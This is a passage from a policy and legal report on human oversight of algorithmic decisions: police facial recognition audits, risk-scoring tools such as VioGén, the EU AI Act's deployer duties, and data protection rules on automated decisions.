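The ICO had no chance to examine the problem while the police were deciding what to do about it. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Police chiefs had known since September 2024, about 14 months earlier. An operator also could not have compensated for the bias without being told of it.

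Better software should help, but it won't necessarily remove the disparity. CaraComp cites research, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, in which the best-performing system of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Even with a ratio that large, the error rate can be very low for everyone, so the number of people affected depends on how many searches the police run.

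### What the data protection audits examined

The ICO (2025) audited South Wales Police and Gwent Police first. In its August 2025 summary of that audit, it stressed that data protection law already required any use of people's faces to be lawful, fair and proportionate. It later audited other forces, including Leicestershire, where it looked at retrospective searches because the force was not then using live cameras.

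In August 2026 the office summarised the results in an outcomes report. The audits had produced 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them in full or in part, according to Local Government Lawyer. An audit of the Metropolitan Police in November 2026 added 29 more. These totals give some idea of how much needed fixing but not of how serious the problems were, since a missing signature and an untested algorithm could each lead to one recommendation.

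Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live than for retrospective facial recognition. This may be because live cameras attract protests and press attention, while retrospective searches happen out of public view. The ICO asked for clearer senior oversight, training, better records of where images came from and who received them, and checks on accuracy and bias. The HMICFRS inspectors independently found weaknesses in several of the same areas, so the problems are unlikely to be confined to a few unusual files.

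The Essex Police case shows that an audit result is a poor guide to accuracy. The ICO gave the force a "reasonable" level of assurance for live facial recognition and a "high" level for retrospective searches, the reverse of the national pattern, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The force had already suspended its live cameras over possible bias, but it could still receive a "reasonable" rating because the auditors were assessing how well it complied with data protection law. They noted that staff had escalated the accuracy problem to a working group and a strategic board, which is evidence of good management but doesn't make the cameras fairer.

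The audits also depended on the forces' cooperation. The ICO's *Essex Police* (2026) records that the force consented to its audit. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO had agreed the scope of its first audit with the forces concerned, and that the published results left questions unanswered. A force that expects to do badly has little reason to volunteer, so the audited forces may perform better than average.

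Outside researchers using different criteria reached a much less favourable conclusion. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), from the University of Cambridge, offered a checklist of legal and ethical standards that people outside the police could apply. The researchers applied it to three deployments in London and South Wales, and all three failed. They assessed mainly what the forces had published, so a force could fail because it hadn't published a good safeguard. The ICO's auditors could see internal records, but they examined a narrower question.

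### Scotland: poor photographs and missing data

A 2025 Scottish review found problems with the custody photographs that facial recognition systems compare other images with. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, learned during the review that images Police Scotland had supplied to the national database were of insufficient quality.

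Poor custody photographs weaken both the software and the human check. The algorithm has less detail to build a template from, and the operator has to compare faces using the same bad picture. The person and the machine can therefore make the same error even if they judge faces quite differently. Poor custody photographs are also among the easier faults to correct, because the police control the lighting and the camera in a custody suite, but not in CCTV footage of a suspect.

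The reviewers also found a lack of data on how Scottish officers used the searches, according to Computer Weekly. Without that data, Police Scotland could not show how often a search helped solve a crime or led officers to the wrong person. Steve Johnson, an assistant chief constable, replied that the force would consider the recommendations in full and that work to improve custody images had already begun.

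### What officers do with live alerts

The closest study of officers' decisions on the street is now seven years old. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the trial deployments for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They watched officers in the control van and on the pavement, so they saw judgements that a log of stops and arrests would omit.

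Officers dismissed 16 of the 42 analysed alerts as not credible and decided to act on the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

These numbers give a rough upper limit on the share of false alerts that officers caught in the field. If all 16 dismissed alerts were false, officers caught 16 of at least 30 errors, or at most about 53%. The true share could be lower, because some dismissed alerts may have been correct and some of the people who got away may have been wrong matches. Even 53% is well below the 81% that volunteers achieved in Howard and colleagues' experiment without labels, although the officers knew that a mistake meant stopping a stranger. Fussey and Murray observed that officers tended to presume they should intervene, and sometimes set out to stop a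 person before the assessment was complete.

The software has improved greatly since the trials, so the proportion of wrong alerts in them does not show how often today's cameras are wrong. The officers' behaviour may have changed less. Of the ten people wrongly flagged in London in 2024–25, officers let at most four pass on sight. That rate is similar to or lower than the rate in the trials, though ten cases are too few to show a trend.

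More recent trials have reported very few errors but have given little detail about the human part of the process. In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras that staff switched on and monitored remotely while officers waited in the street. The force reported one false alert from almost half a million faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the force had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the figure.

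Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial in 2026, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts, Bot Mutiny reports, citing the Guardian. That is one false alert for every 153,000 faces, about twice the London rate for 2024–25. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate. The nine errors could be as much as 7% of all alerts, if every arrest followed a separate correct alert and there were no other correct alerts.

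The headline figures from the two police forces do not show what the reviewers contributed. Nine incorrect alerts might mean that officers recognised nine errors immediately, or that they stopped nine innocent people. A useful record would include the officer's first judgement of each alert, whether a stop followed and what the identity check found. Fussey and Murray had to stand beside the officers to collect this information, but a force could log it routinely.

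Some biases never appear as false alerts. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police stopped using its cameras after researchers found them significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups. Suppose a camera recognises nearly every Black person on the watchlist but only half of the white people. Even if every alert were correct and an officer checked each one perfectly, the officer would still stop a disproportionate number of Black people, because the officer would not see the white suspects the camera missed. Uncovering the difference requires a test that sends known people past the camera, or a comparable experiment.

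Officers can also introduce a disparity. South Wales Police lets officers use a phone to scan a person they choose, and in 2025 people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those selected, compared with about 7% of the population, according to freedom of information figures reported by Bot Mutiny. The people officers meet on patrol don't exactly match the population of the whole police area, so some of the gap may reflect where and when officers work. But officers choose whom to scan before the algorithm runs, so a more accurate algorithm would not change that choice.

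### How often officials depart from a risk score

Spain uses a system called VioGén on a large scale. The interior ministry introduced it in 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse will be abused again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level that influences how much protection the woman receives. Satariano and Toll Pifarré (2024), in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*, reported that officers accept the system's risk level 95% of the time.

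Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, found in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. The rule makes sense if the worst mistake is to leave a woman unprotected. It also means that the 95% figure does not measure agreement, because an officer who thought a score was too high could not record that.

RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, among other risks. Staff score the prisoner on a list of factors, and the result can affect parole decisions. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, reported in 2021 that staff departed from the tool's result in only 3.2% of cases.

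Such low override rates may be a sign of automation bias, but they are also appropriate if the system is rarely wrong. The override rate counts both the errors that officials correct and the correct scores that they wrongly change, and it depends on how many errors the system made. The table shows two hypothetical agencies with the same override rate but very different results.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
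|---|---|---|
| Scores that are wrong | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong scores that officials correct | 80% | 20% |
| Right scores that officials wrongly change | 1% | 1.2% |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Cases decided wrongly after review | 2% | 17% |

Officials at Agency A catch most of the errors, while those at Agency B miss four out of five. An auditor who saw only the override rate could not tell the agencies apart, and a target for overrides would push staff at Agency A to change correct scores. A high override rate is also hard to interpret, since it could come from alert officials, a bad system or a habit of ignoring the tool.

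Even outcomes can be a misleading measure of how well human checks work. Satariano and Toll Pifarré report that a judicial review of 98 killings of women in the VioGén system found that 55 had negligible or low risk scores. In those cases, neither the score nor the officer's judgement led to a warning. But most women in the system receive low scores, so some deaths would occur among them even if the scores ranked risk well. To judge the officers, one would need to know what they could have seen at the time, and how women whose scores they raised fared compared with similar women whose scores they left unchanged.

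Risk judgments are also hard to check when officials act to prevent the predicted outcome. If an officer raises a woman's risk level, the police protect her and nothing happens, no one can tell from the record whether the officer spotted a real danger or overreacted. Parole decisions have the same problem, because a prisoner who is kept inside cannot prove the prediction wrong.

### A fault that tested the screeners

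A technical fault in the child-protection tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to separate good overrides from bad ones. The tool calculates a score from public records, and the call screener then decides whether to open an investigation. For a time, the fault fed the tool wrong values for some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low without knowing about the fault.

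De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners changed how they made decisions after the county introduced the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right. This held even for the highest scores, where a screener needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated.

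This finding is the best evidence from real use that people can catch a system's errors, and it contrasts sharply with the face-matching experiments. The most likely reason is that the screeners had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records directly, so the fault in the score did not affect their own information. An investigator also has independent information, but a facial recognition operator does not.

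The researchers could not establish which decision was best for each child. Screeners who departed from a faulty score moved closer to the corrected score, but that score is also only a prediction. The evidence also comes from a single county, where screeners had worked without an algorithm until 2016 and were still used to judging calls for themselves. Staff who have only ever worked with a score might do worse.

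The fault was also unusually easy to measure, because engineers could correct the inputs and see what the tool should have shown. When a model is wrong for a deeper reason, such as records that cover poor families more fully than rich ones, rerunning it produces the same wrong score. A comparison like De-Arteaga and colleagues' would then count a screener who followed that score as correct.

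## What does the EU AI Act require of deployers?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them, and requires deployers to assign people who are able to do so. Breaches can lead to fines. Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The ban on most live facial recognition by police is already in force.

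The Act covers deployers in the EU, and deployers elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It does not govern an ordinary search by a British police force.

### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

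- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider of face recognition software might display the similarity score on screen and state in the instructions that operators need training before using the software.

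Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest item on the list. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, wrong labels misled people even after the researchers told them to ignore the labels. The power to override is more concrete. Spain's VioGén system allows overrides in only one direction. Such a limit is hard to reconcile with a right to reverse the output "in any particular situation", even if it is meant to protect people.

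### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out most of the deployer's duties. It requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time per case or staffing level, and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A benefits agency could therefore formally comply by giving trained caseworkers two minutes to review each fraud flag, unless the provider's instructions require more or a regulator decides that two minutes is not "necessary support".

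The duty to follow the provider's instructions could restrict a deployer's choice of settings. The Act sets no match threshold for face recognition, so a police force can choose its own unless the instructions give a minimum. If they do, a force that sets a lower threshold to get more leads would be breaking the law.

Deployers must also monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend it and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Essex Police chose to pause its cameras after finding possible bias, but an EU force in the same position would have to pause them and report the problem.

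Deployers must report a "serious incident" faster, first to the provider and then to the authorities. The definition includes death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest could qualify without any physical injury. Police do not have to include sensitive operational data in these reports.

Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is a short minimum for criminal justice, where a case can easily take longer to reach trial. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database of such systems.

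According to the draft guidelines discussed below, a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system built for another purpose to a high-risk use. A council that bought software to count visitors and adapted it to identify them would have to meet the design requirements itself.

The Omnibus changed the AI literacy duty, which applies to every deployer regardless of the level of risk. The new Article 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Anyone who oversees a high-risk system must still have the necessary competence, and a deployer could not defend an incompetent reviewer by showing that it had offered a course.

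### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. *Recital 96* of the Act gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A shop that scans customers' faces or a warehouse that monitors its staff would not normally have to do the assessment, even if the system affects many people.

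The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must contain. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It also describes its human oversight measures and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. If any of this changes, the deployer has to update the assessment.

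The deployer sends the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval, publish the assessment or consult the people affected. The authority can learn from the form that a police force plans to rely on human review, but the form does not have to include evidence that the reviewers catch errors.

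Many deployers must already carry out a data protection impact assessment for the same system. The Omnibus lets them refer to that assessment, or copy the relevant parts, in their fundamental rights impact assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but an organisation might reuse its analysis of data security without assessing harms such as wrongful arrest.

### Adding a human does not make a system low-risk

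All these duties depend on the high-risk label, so providers have a reason to avoid it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject the argument that a system avoids the label if it only advises and a person decides. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, which human involvement does not change, even if the person can overturn the output. High-risk systems must have human oversight, and its presence is not evidence that a system is safe.

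A provider can exempt a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Human involvement may help show that the task is this limited. Software that sorts scanned visa documents into fixed folders could qualify, but software that ranks them by usefulness could not, because the ranking affects what the official looks at.

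No exemption covers profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. A fraud score for a benefit claimant would normally be profiling. The Commission also treats linked programs as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, so a provider cannot gain an exemption by splitting a scoring tool into parts that look harmless.

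Providers judge for themselves whether a system is exempt from high-risk classification. They must document their reasons and register the system in the EU database, and authorities can reclassify it and impose penalties. A deployer that accepts a wrong self-assessment may run a risky system with none of the Act's high-risk safeguards, so the Commission encourages buyers to check the database.

### Live identification by police

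The strictest biometric rule, in Article 5 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*), bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to locate or identify suspects in certain serious crimes that the Act lists.

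Even in these cases, national law must permit the use, and police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In a justified emergency, police can begin without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

London's deployments would not fit these limits, because the Metropolitan Police also uses its cameras for routine checks on registered sex offenders, which none of the exceptions seems to cover.

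Police cannot avoid the ban by briefly delaying the search, because the definition of "real-time" includes short delays. The ban covers only law enforcement, so it does not apply to a shop that compares customers with a list of suspected thieves. However, the shop's system is high-risk, and data protection law may still forbid the practice.

The ban also covers only "remote" identification, which works without the person's active involvement. The Commission's draft describes a fenced area at a public event where visitors must stand in a marked zone and face a scanner, which compares them with a watchlist of terrorism suspects. The draft treats these visitors as actively involved, so the system is not remote. The same software would be remote if it used a scanner mounted on a lamp post. This distinction makes sense if the main harm is secret mass surveillance, but less sense if the harm is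 a false alert, because facing the scanner willingly does little to help a visitor wrongly identified as a terrorism suspect.

### Retrospective searches and the 48-hour rule

Article 26(10) governs retrospective searches by police, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. For a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime, police must request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They must ask beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. The 48-hour limit applies to the request, not the decision, so a search could run for longer before anyone rules on it. If the request is refused, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

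The authorisation requirement has a large exception for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Under the Commission's draft, this exception covers police trying to find out who a person is. Trying to find out where a suspect is counts as a targeted search, which needs authorisation.

Comparing the face in a CCTV still with a police database is therefore initial identification. Most retrospective searches by UK police are probably of this kind and would not need authorisation under the Act. Police would need authorisation to trace a known suspect's movements through footage from several stations, or to confirm for a prosecution that a known suspect appears in a recording.

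The draft does not apply its own test consistently. One of its examples of initial identification is an airport searching its cameras for "the presence (the location)" of someone the police are looking for. That sounds like a question about where the person is. The draft adds that further searches after a match would no longer count as initial.

Authorisation does more to protect people from being tracked than from being misidentified. A judge can ask whether police need to search a whole weekend's footage from every station in a city, but is no better placed than the operator to tell two similar faces apart. Misidentification is most likely when police do not yet know whom they are looking for, and the rule exempts searches at that stage.

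Other parts of Article 26(10) apply to initial identification too. Every search must be linked to a crime, a threat of one, a criminal proceeding or a specific missing person, so scanning everyone who attended a demonstration to look for offenders would be illegal. Police must document each use in the case file and submit annual reports to the market surveillance and data protection authorities.

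They also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. It is hard to say what besides the output would be enough. The Commission's draft suggests that further analysis could include checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time, which an officer cannot learn by looking at the match again. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, has its own rule on solely automated decisions.

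### When two people must confirm a match

Article 14(5) bars deployers from acting on an identification by a remote biometric system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule covers both live and retrospective systems, whether the deployer is public or private. Because it is one of the provider's obligations, it applies to deployers mainly through the instructions for use.

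The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how similar the two reviewers' mistakes are. In the earlier example, one good reviewer left about 86 true alerts and 20 false ones. If an equally good second reviewer makes mistakes independently, and the deployer acts only when both agree, about 81 true alerts and 4 false ones remain.

That is too optimistic if almost everyone misjudges certain faces. Suppose, as before, that half of the false alerts are close lookalikes and each reviewer catches only 30% of those. Two reviewers would then let through about two ordinary errors and 25 lookalikes. That is many fewer than the 45 errors one reviewer would miss, but far more than four.

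It matters that the two people verify the match "separately", because the second may simply follow a colleague's confirmation if they can see it. Howard and colleagues found that people adopted identifications from other humans as readily as from a computer. A deployer could hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, though Article 14 does not explicitly require this.

Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses can be exempt from the requirement, but only if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. There is a reasonable argument for exempting live alerts, because an officer who must decide in seconds whether to stop a passer-by may have no colleague available. That argument is weak for retrospective searches, where a second operator could look at the same photographs an hour later.

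If governments use the exemption widely, police could arrest someone after a check by one trained person, while a shop would, oddly, need checks by two before asking a suspected thief to leave.

### Following one search through the rules

Thames Valley Police searched their custody photographs for the face in the footage of the Milton Keynes burglary before arresting Alvi Choudhury. In an EU country with all these duties in force, the system used for that search would be high-risk. The Commission's draft includes an almost identical case, a search for a burglar filmed by a camera on private property.

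Before the first search, the force would have checked that the system was in the EU database, completed its impact assessment and assigned trained operators. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, so the force would have been responsible for the pictures it uploaded. An operator who used a blurred still, or one with several faces, would have struggled to show that it met this standard.

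No judge would have been involved, because police were trying to identify the burglar. Unless national law had exempted the force, two people would have had to confirm the match. They would have compared the same two faces, without having to check where the candidate lived, which was 100 miles away.

The bar on decisions based solely on the output was the rule most likely to prevent the arrest. Thames Valley Police maintains that its officers relied on their own visual assessment. If a second look at the photographs counts as an additional basis, the bar would not have prevented the arrest. The Commission's draft suggests a reading under which officers should have considered where Choudhury was on the day. His work meetings in Southampton would then have been relevant before the arrest instead of after it.

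The Act would have made the most difference once the mistake was known. A record of the search would have been in the case file, and a regulator could have asked to see it. If the arrest breached his fundamental rights, it would have been a serious incident, and the force would have had to report it to the provider and the authorities. In the real case, an officer wrote that there was no need to raise the issue for wider learning.

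### What applies now, and what happens to older systems

The ban on live biometric identification has applied to police in the EU since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The other biometric rules will take effect later, along with the rest of the high-risk duties.

| Date | What applies to deployers |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on live identification by police, with its exceptions; AI literacy duty (softened in July 2026) |
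| 2 December 2027 | Oversight, monitoring, impact assessments, the 48-hour rule and verification by two people |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | The same duties for older AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as the Schengen Information System |

For systems already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private deployers have no final deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same reading. An employer that installs a monitoring system in November 2027 could run it for years without having to assign a competent overseer under Article 26.

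This gives companies a reason to buy a system early and leave it unchanged. That could be harmful where newer software is more accurate, as Cognitec says of its own later versions. Replacing the matching algorithm might well count as a significant change in design, so a deployer that wanted to avoid the new duties could keep the less accurate one. The ban in Article 5, however, applies to old and new systems alike.

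The delay has a practical justification. Providers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the EU has published in its Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk AI, on providers' quality management, appeared in October 2026. The standard on human oversight is still in development, so providers have no agreed way to show that people can oversee their systems "effectively".

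The guidelines on classification are also unfinished. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers are still to come.

### The national security exclusion

None of these rules applies to a system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of organisation using it. The exemption therefore covers a private contractor that searches faces for an intelligence agency, but the agency itself must follow the Act when it helps with an ordinary criminal investigation.

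The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a police force that uses one system to look for both foreign spies and burglars cannot claim that the whole system is exempt. The Commission's draft confirms that the rules on retrospective searches can cover intelligence operations carried out for law enforcement.

It is less clear whether the Act applies to counter-terrorism work. Its definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, which covers much counter-terrorism policing. But governments also describe terrorism as a threat to national security, and the Act does not affect their powers in that area. A police force could therefore need a judge's permission for a live search if it counts as law enforcement, but not be bound by the Act if it counts as national security. Other laws, including national constitutions and human rights law, may still restrict the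 search.

### Does the Act test procedure or effect?

The Act describes the human overseer's job in some detail, but Articles 14, 26 and 27 don't set a minimum share of the software's mistakes that the overseer must catch, or expressly require anyone to measure that share. A deployer could assign trained staff, keep logs and file its impact assessment, and still approve most of those mistakes. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the overseer "needs a real job".

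Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks, so a regulator could find that a useless check breaks the law even if the paperwork is complete. The duty to suspend a dangerous system depends on what the system does. Human oversight is meant to deal with risks that remain after other safeguards, including accuracy requirements for the software.

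A single minimum catch rate would also make little sense, because a retrospective search with a low threshold depends far more on the reviewer than London's live cameras do. The Act allows for this difference by requiring oversight to match the risks and the context.

Deployers should still have a number of their own, even though it is difficult to choose a single number for all systems. A police force could plant errors, measure the share its operators catch, and report the result each year. Without such a test, a regulator can check whether reviewers were trained but has little basis for judging whether their oversight works. The Omnibus calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and these could recommend the measurement before the duties begin to apply.

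## When does human involvement in a decision about personal data count as meaningful?

EU and British data protection law restrict decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. The restrictions apply unless a person is meaningfully involved. Broadly, that person must examine the individual case and have the knowledge and authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. These rules already apply, unlike most of the AI Act's oversight duties, and they cover simple scoring formulas as well as AI.

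### What the law restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefits has a legal effect, and refusing them a loan can be similarly significant.

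An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Stricter conditions apply to special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify someone. A solely automated decision may use them only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest based in law, and only with suitable safeguards. These conditions don't cover criminal records, which people may also consider sensitive, because they fall under a separate article of the GDPR.

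Police and prosecutors follow the Law Enforcement Directive instead. Its Article 11, *Automated individual decision-making* (2020), requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Consent does not lift the prohibition, presumably because a suspect is rarely free to refuse. The article also bans profiling that results in discrimination based on special categories of data.

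Regulators have read a requirement of "meaningful" human involvement into Article 22, although the article doesn't use the word. In 2018, EU data protection authorities adopted joint guidelines that warn organisations not to fabricate human involvement to avoid the rule. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, equates a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. If any human involvement were enough, an employee could remove a decision from Article 22's scope by clicking "approve".

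### Why a nominal human is tempting

An organisation that openly automates a serious decision needs one of the three exceptions, and staff to deal with people who contest the result. If it has an employee approve each output, it can claim that Article 22 does not apply. The person affected may then be worse off than under full automation, because the article's right to human intervention comes only with decisions in which no human was meaningfully involved. (Other rights, such as access to one's data, remain.)

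According to *Meaningful human involvement*, most British employers the ICO spoke to described their recruitment software as decision support because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO found that, in practice, managers were unlikely to look closely at applicants with low scores.

In one case study, software marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager issued them. Applicants for the same job can therefore have different legal rights, depending on whether the manager read their answers.

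A manager with hundreds of applications will probably spend their time on those the software has rated most likely to succeed. The case study doesn't suggest that anyone set out to evade the law.

### Air passengers and the review of automated hits

In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a system in which human review was already compulsory. A 2016 directive makes airlines send passengers' booking data to a special unit in each EU country. The unit's software checks the data against police databases and against criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must review each hit individually before passing it on. The case began when Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive.

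The Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. In its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), it said that respect for fundamental rights limits the directive's powers to what is strictly necessary. In the judgment, the Court noted that human reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of every six people the software flagged were wrong matches, so without that review, most of the people brought to the authorities' attention would have been ordinary travellers.

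The Court therefore required each country to give its reviewers clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime. It also required reviewers to document their work so that others can check its lawfulness. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's.

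The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weights of those criteria, without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, quotes the Court's concern that it might be impossible to understand why an opaque program had flagged someone. A reviewer who doesn't know why the software flagged a passenger can't judge whether the reason was good, and the passenger can't effectively challenge the result in court.

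The ruling is less clear about models that engineers train once and then freeze. Such a model does not rewrite its own criteria, so the ban on self-learning may not cover it. But a frozen model can be just as hard to understand, so the Court's argument about opacity would apply equally. The judgment also interprets the passenger data directive, not Article 22, so it does not directly bind a benefits agency.

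### Uber drivers and the symbolic act

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a less convincing review in April 2023, in a case where Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said a specialist team had investigated and two team members had to agree before an account was permanently closed. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

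The appeal court disagreed, finding that the human intervention was not much more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 applied. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its employees had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers before deciding. The court readily found a significant effect, because drivers who lose their accounts lose the income that depends on them.

Uber lost largely because it could not prove what its staff had done. Placing the burden of proof on the company is sensible, since a driver cannot know how long its staff spent on a case. The ruling also shows that requiring two people to agree, as the AI Act will for biometric matches, adds little if neither has investigated.

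### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, argued instead that it made no decisions, because the banks that bought its scores did. Each score is the probability that someone will repay a debt. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated hers. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

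In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court objected that, on SCHUFA's view, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

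The Court also treated the Article 22 "right not to be subject" to automated decisions as a prohibition, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. This settled an old argument, because some lawyers had read it as a right that a person had to invoke.

It is uncertain how strong the reliance must be. Frequent agreement with a score doesn't prove deference, as the VioGén figures showed, so a court would need to know what else the decision-maker looked at and whether that information ever changed the result.

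### The British test

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

The Act gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions than the GDPR does. If a decision uses no special category data, they can generally automate it on most of the usual legal grounds, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports. The restrictions for special category data remain close to the old ones.

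Police can skip the four safeguards if this is necessary, for example, to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decision does not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody uses that opportunity.

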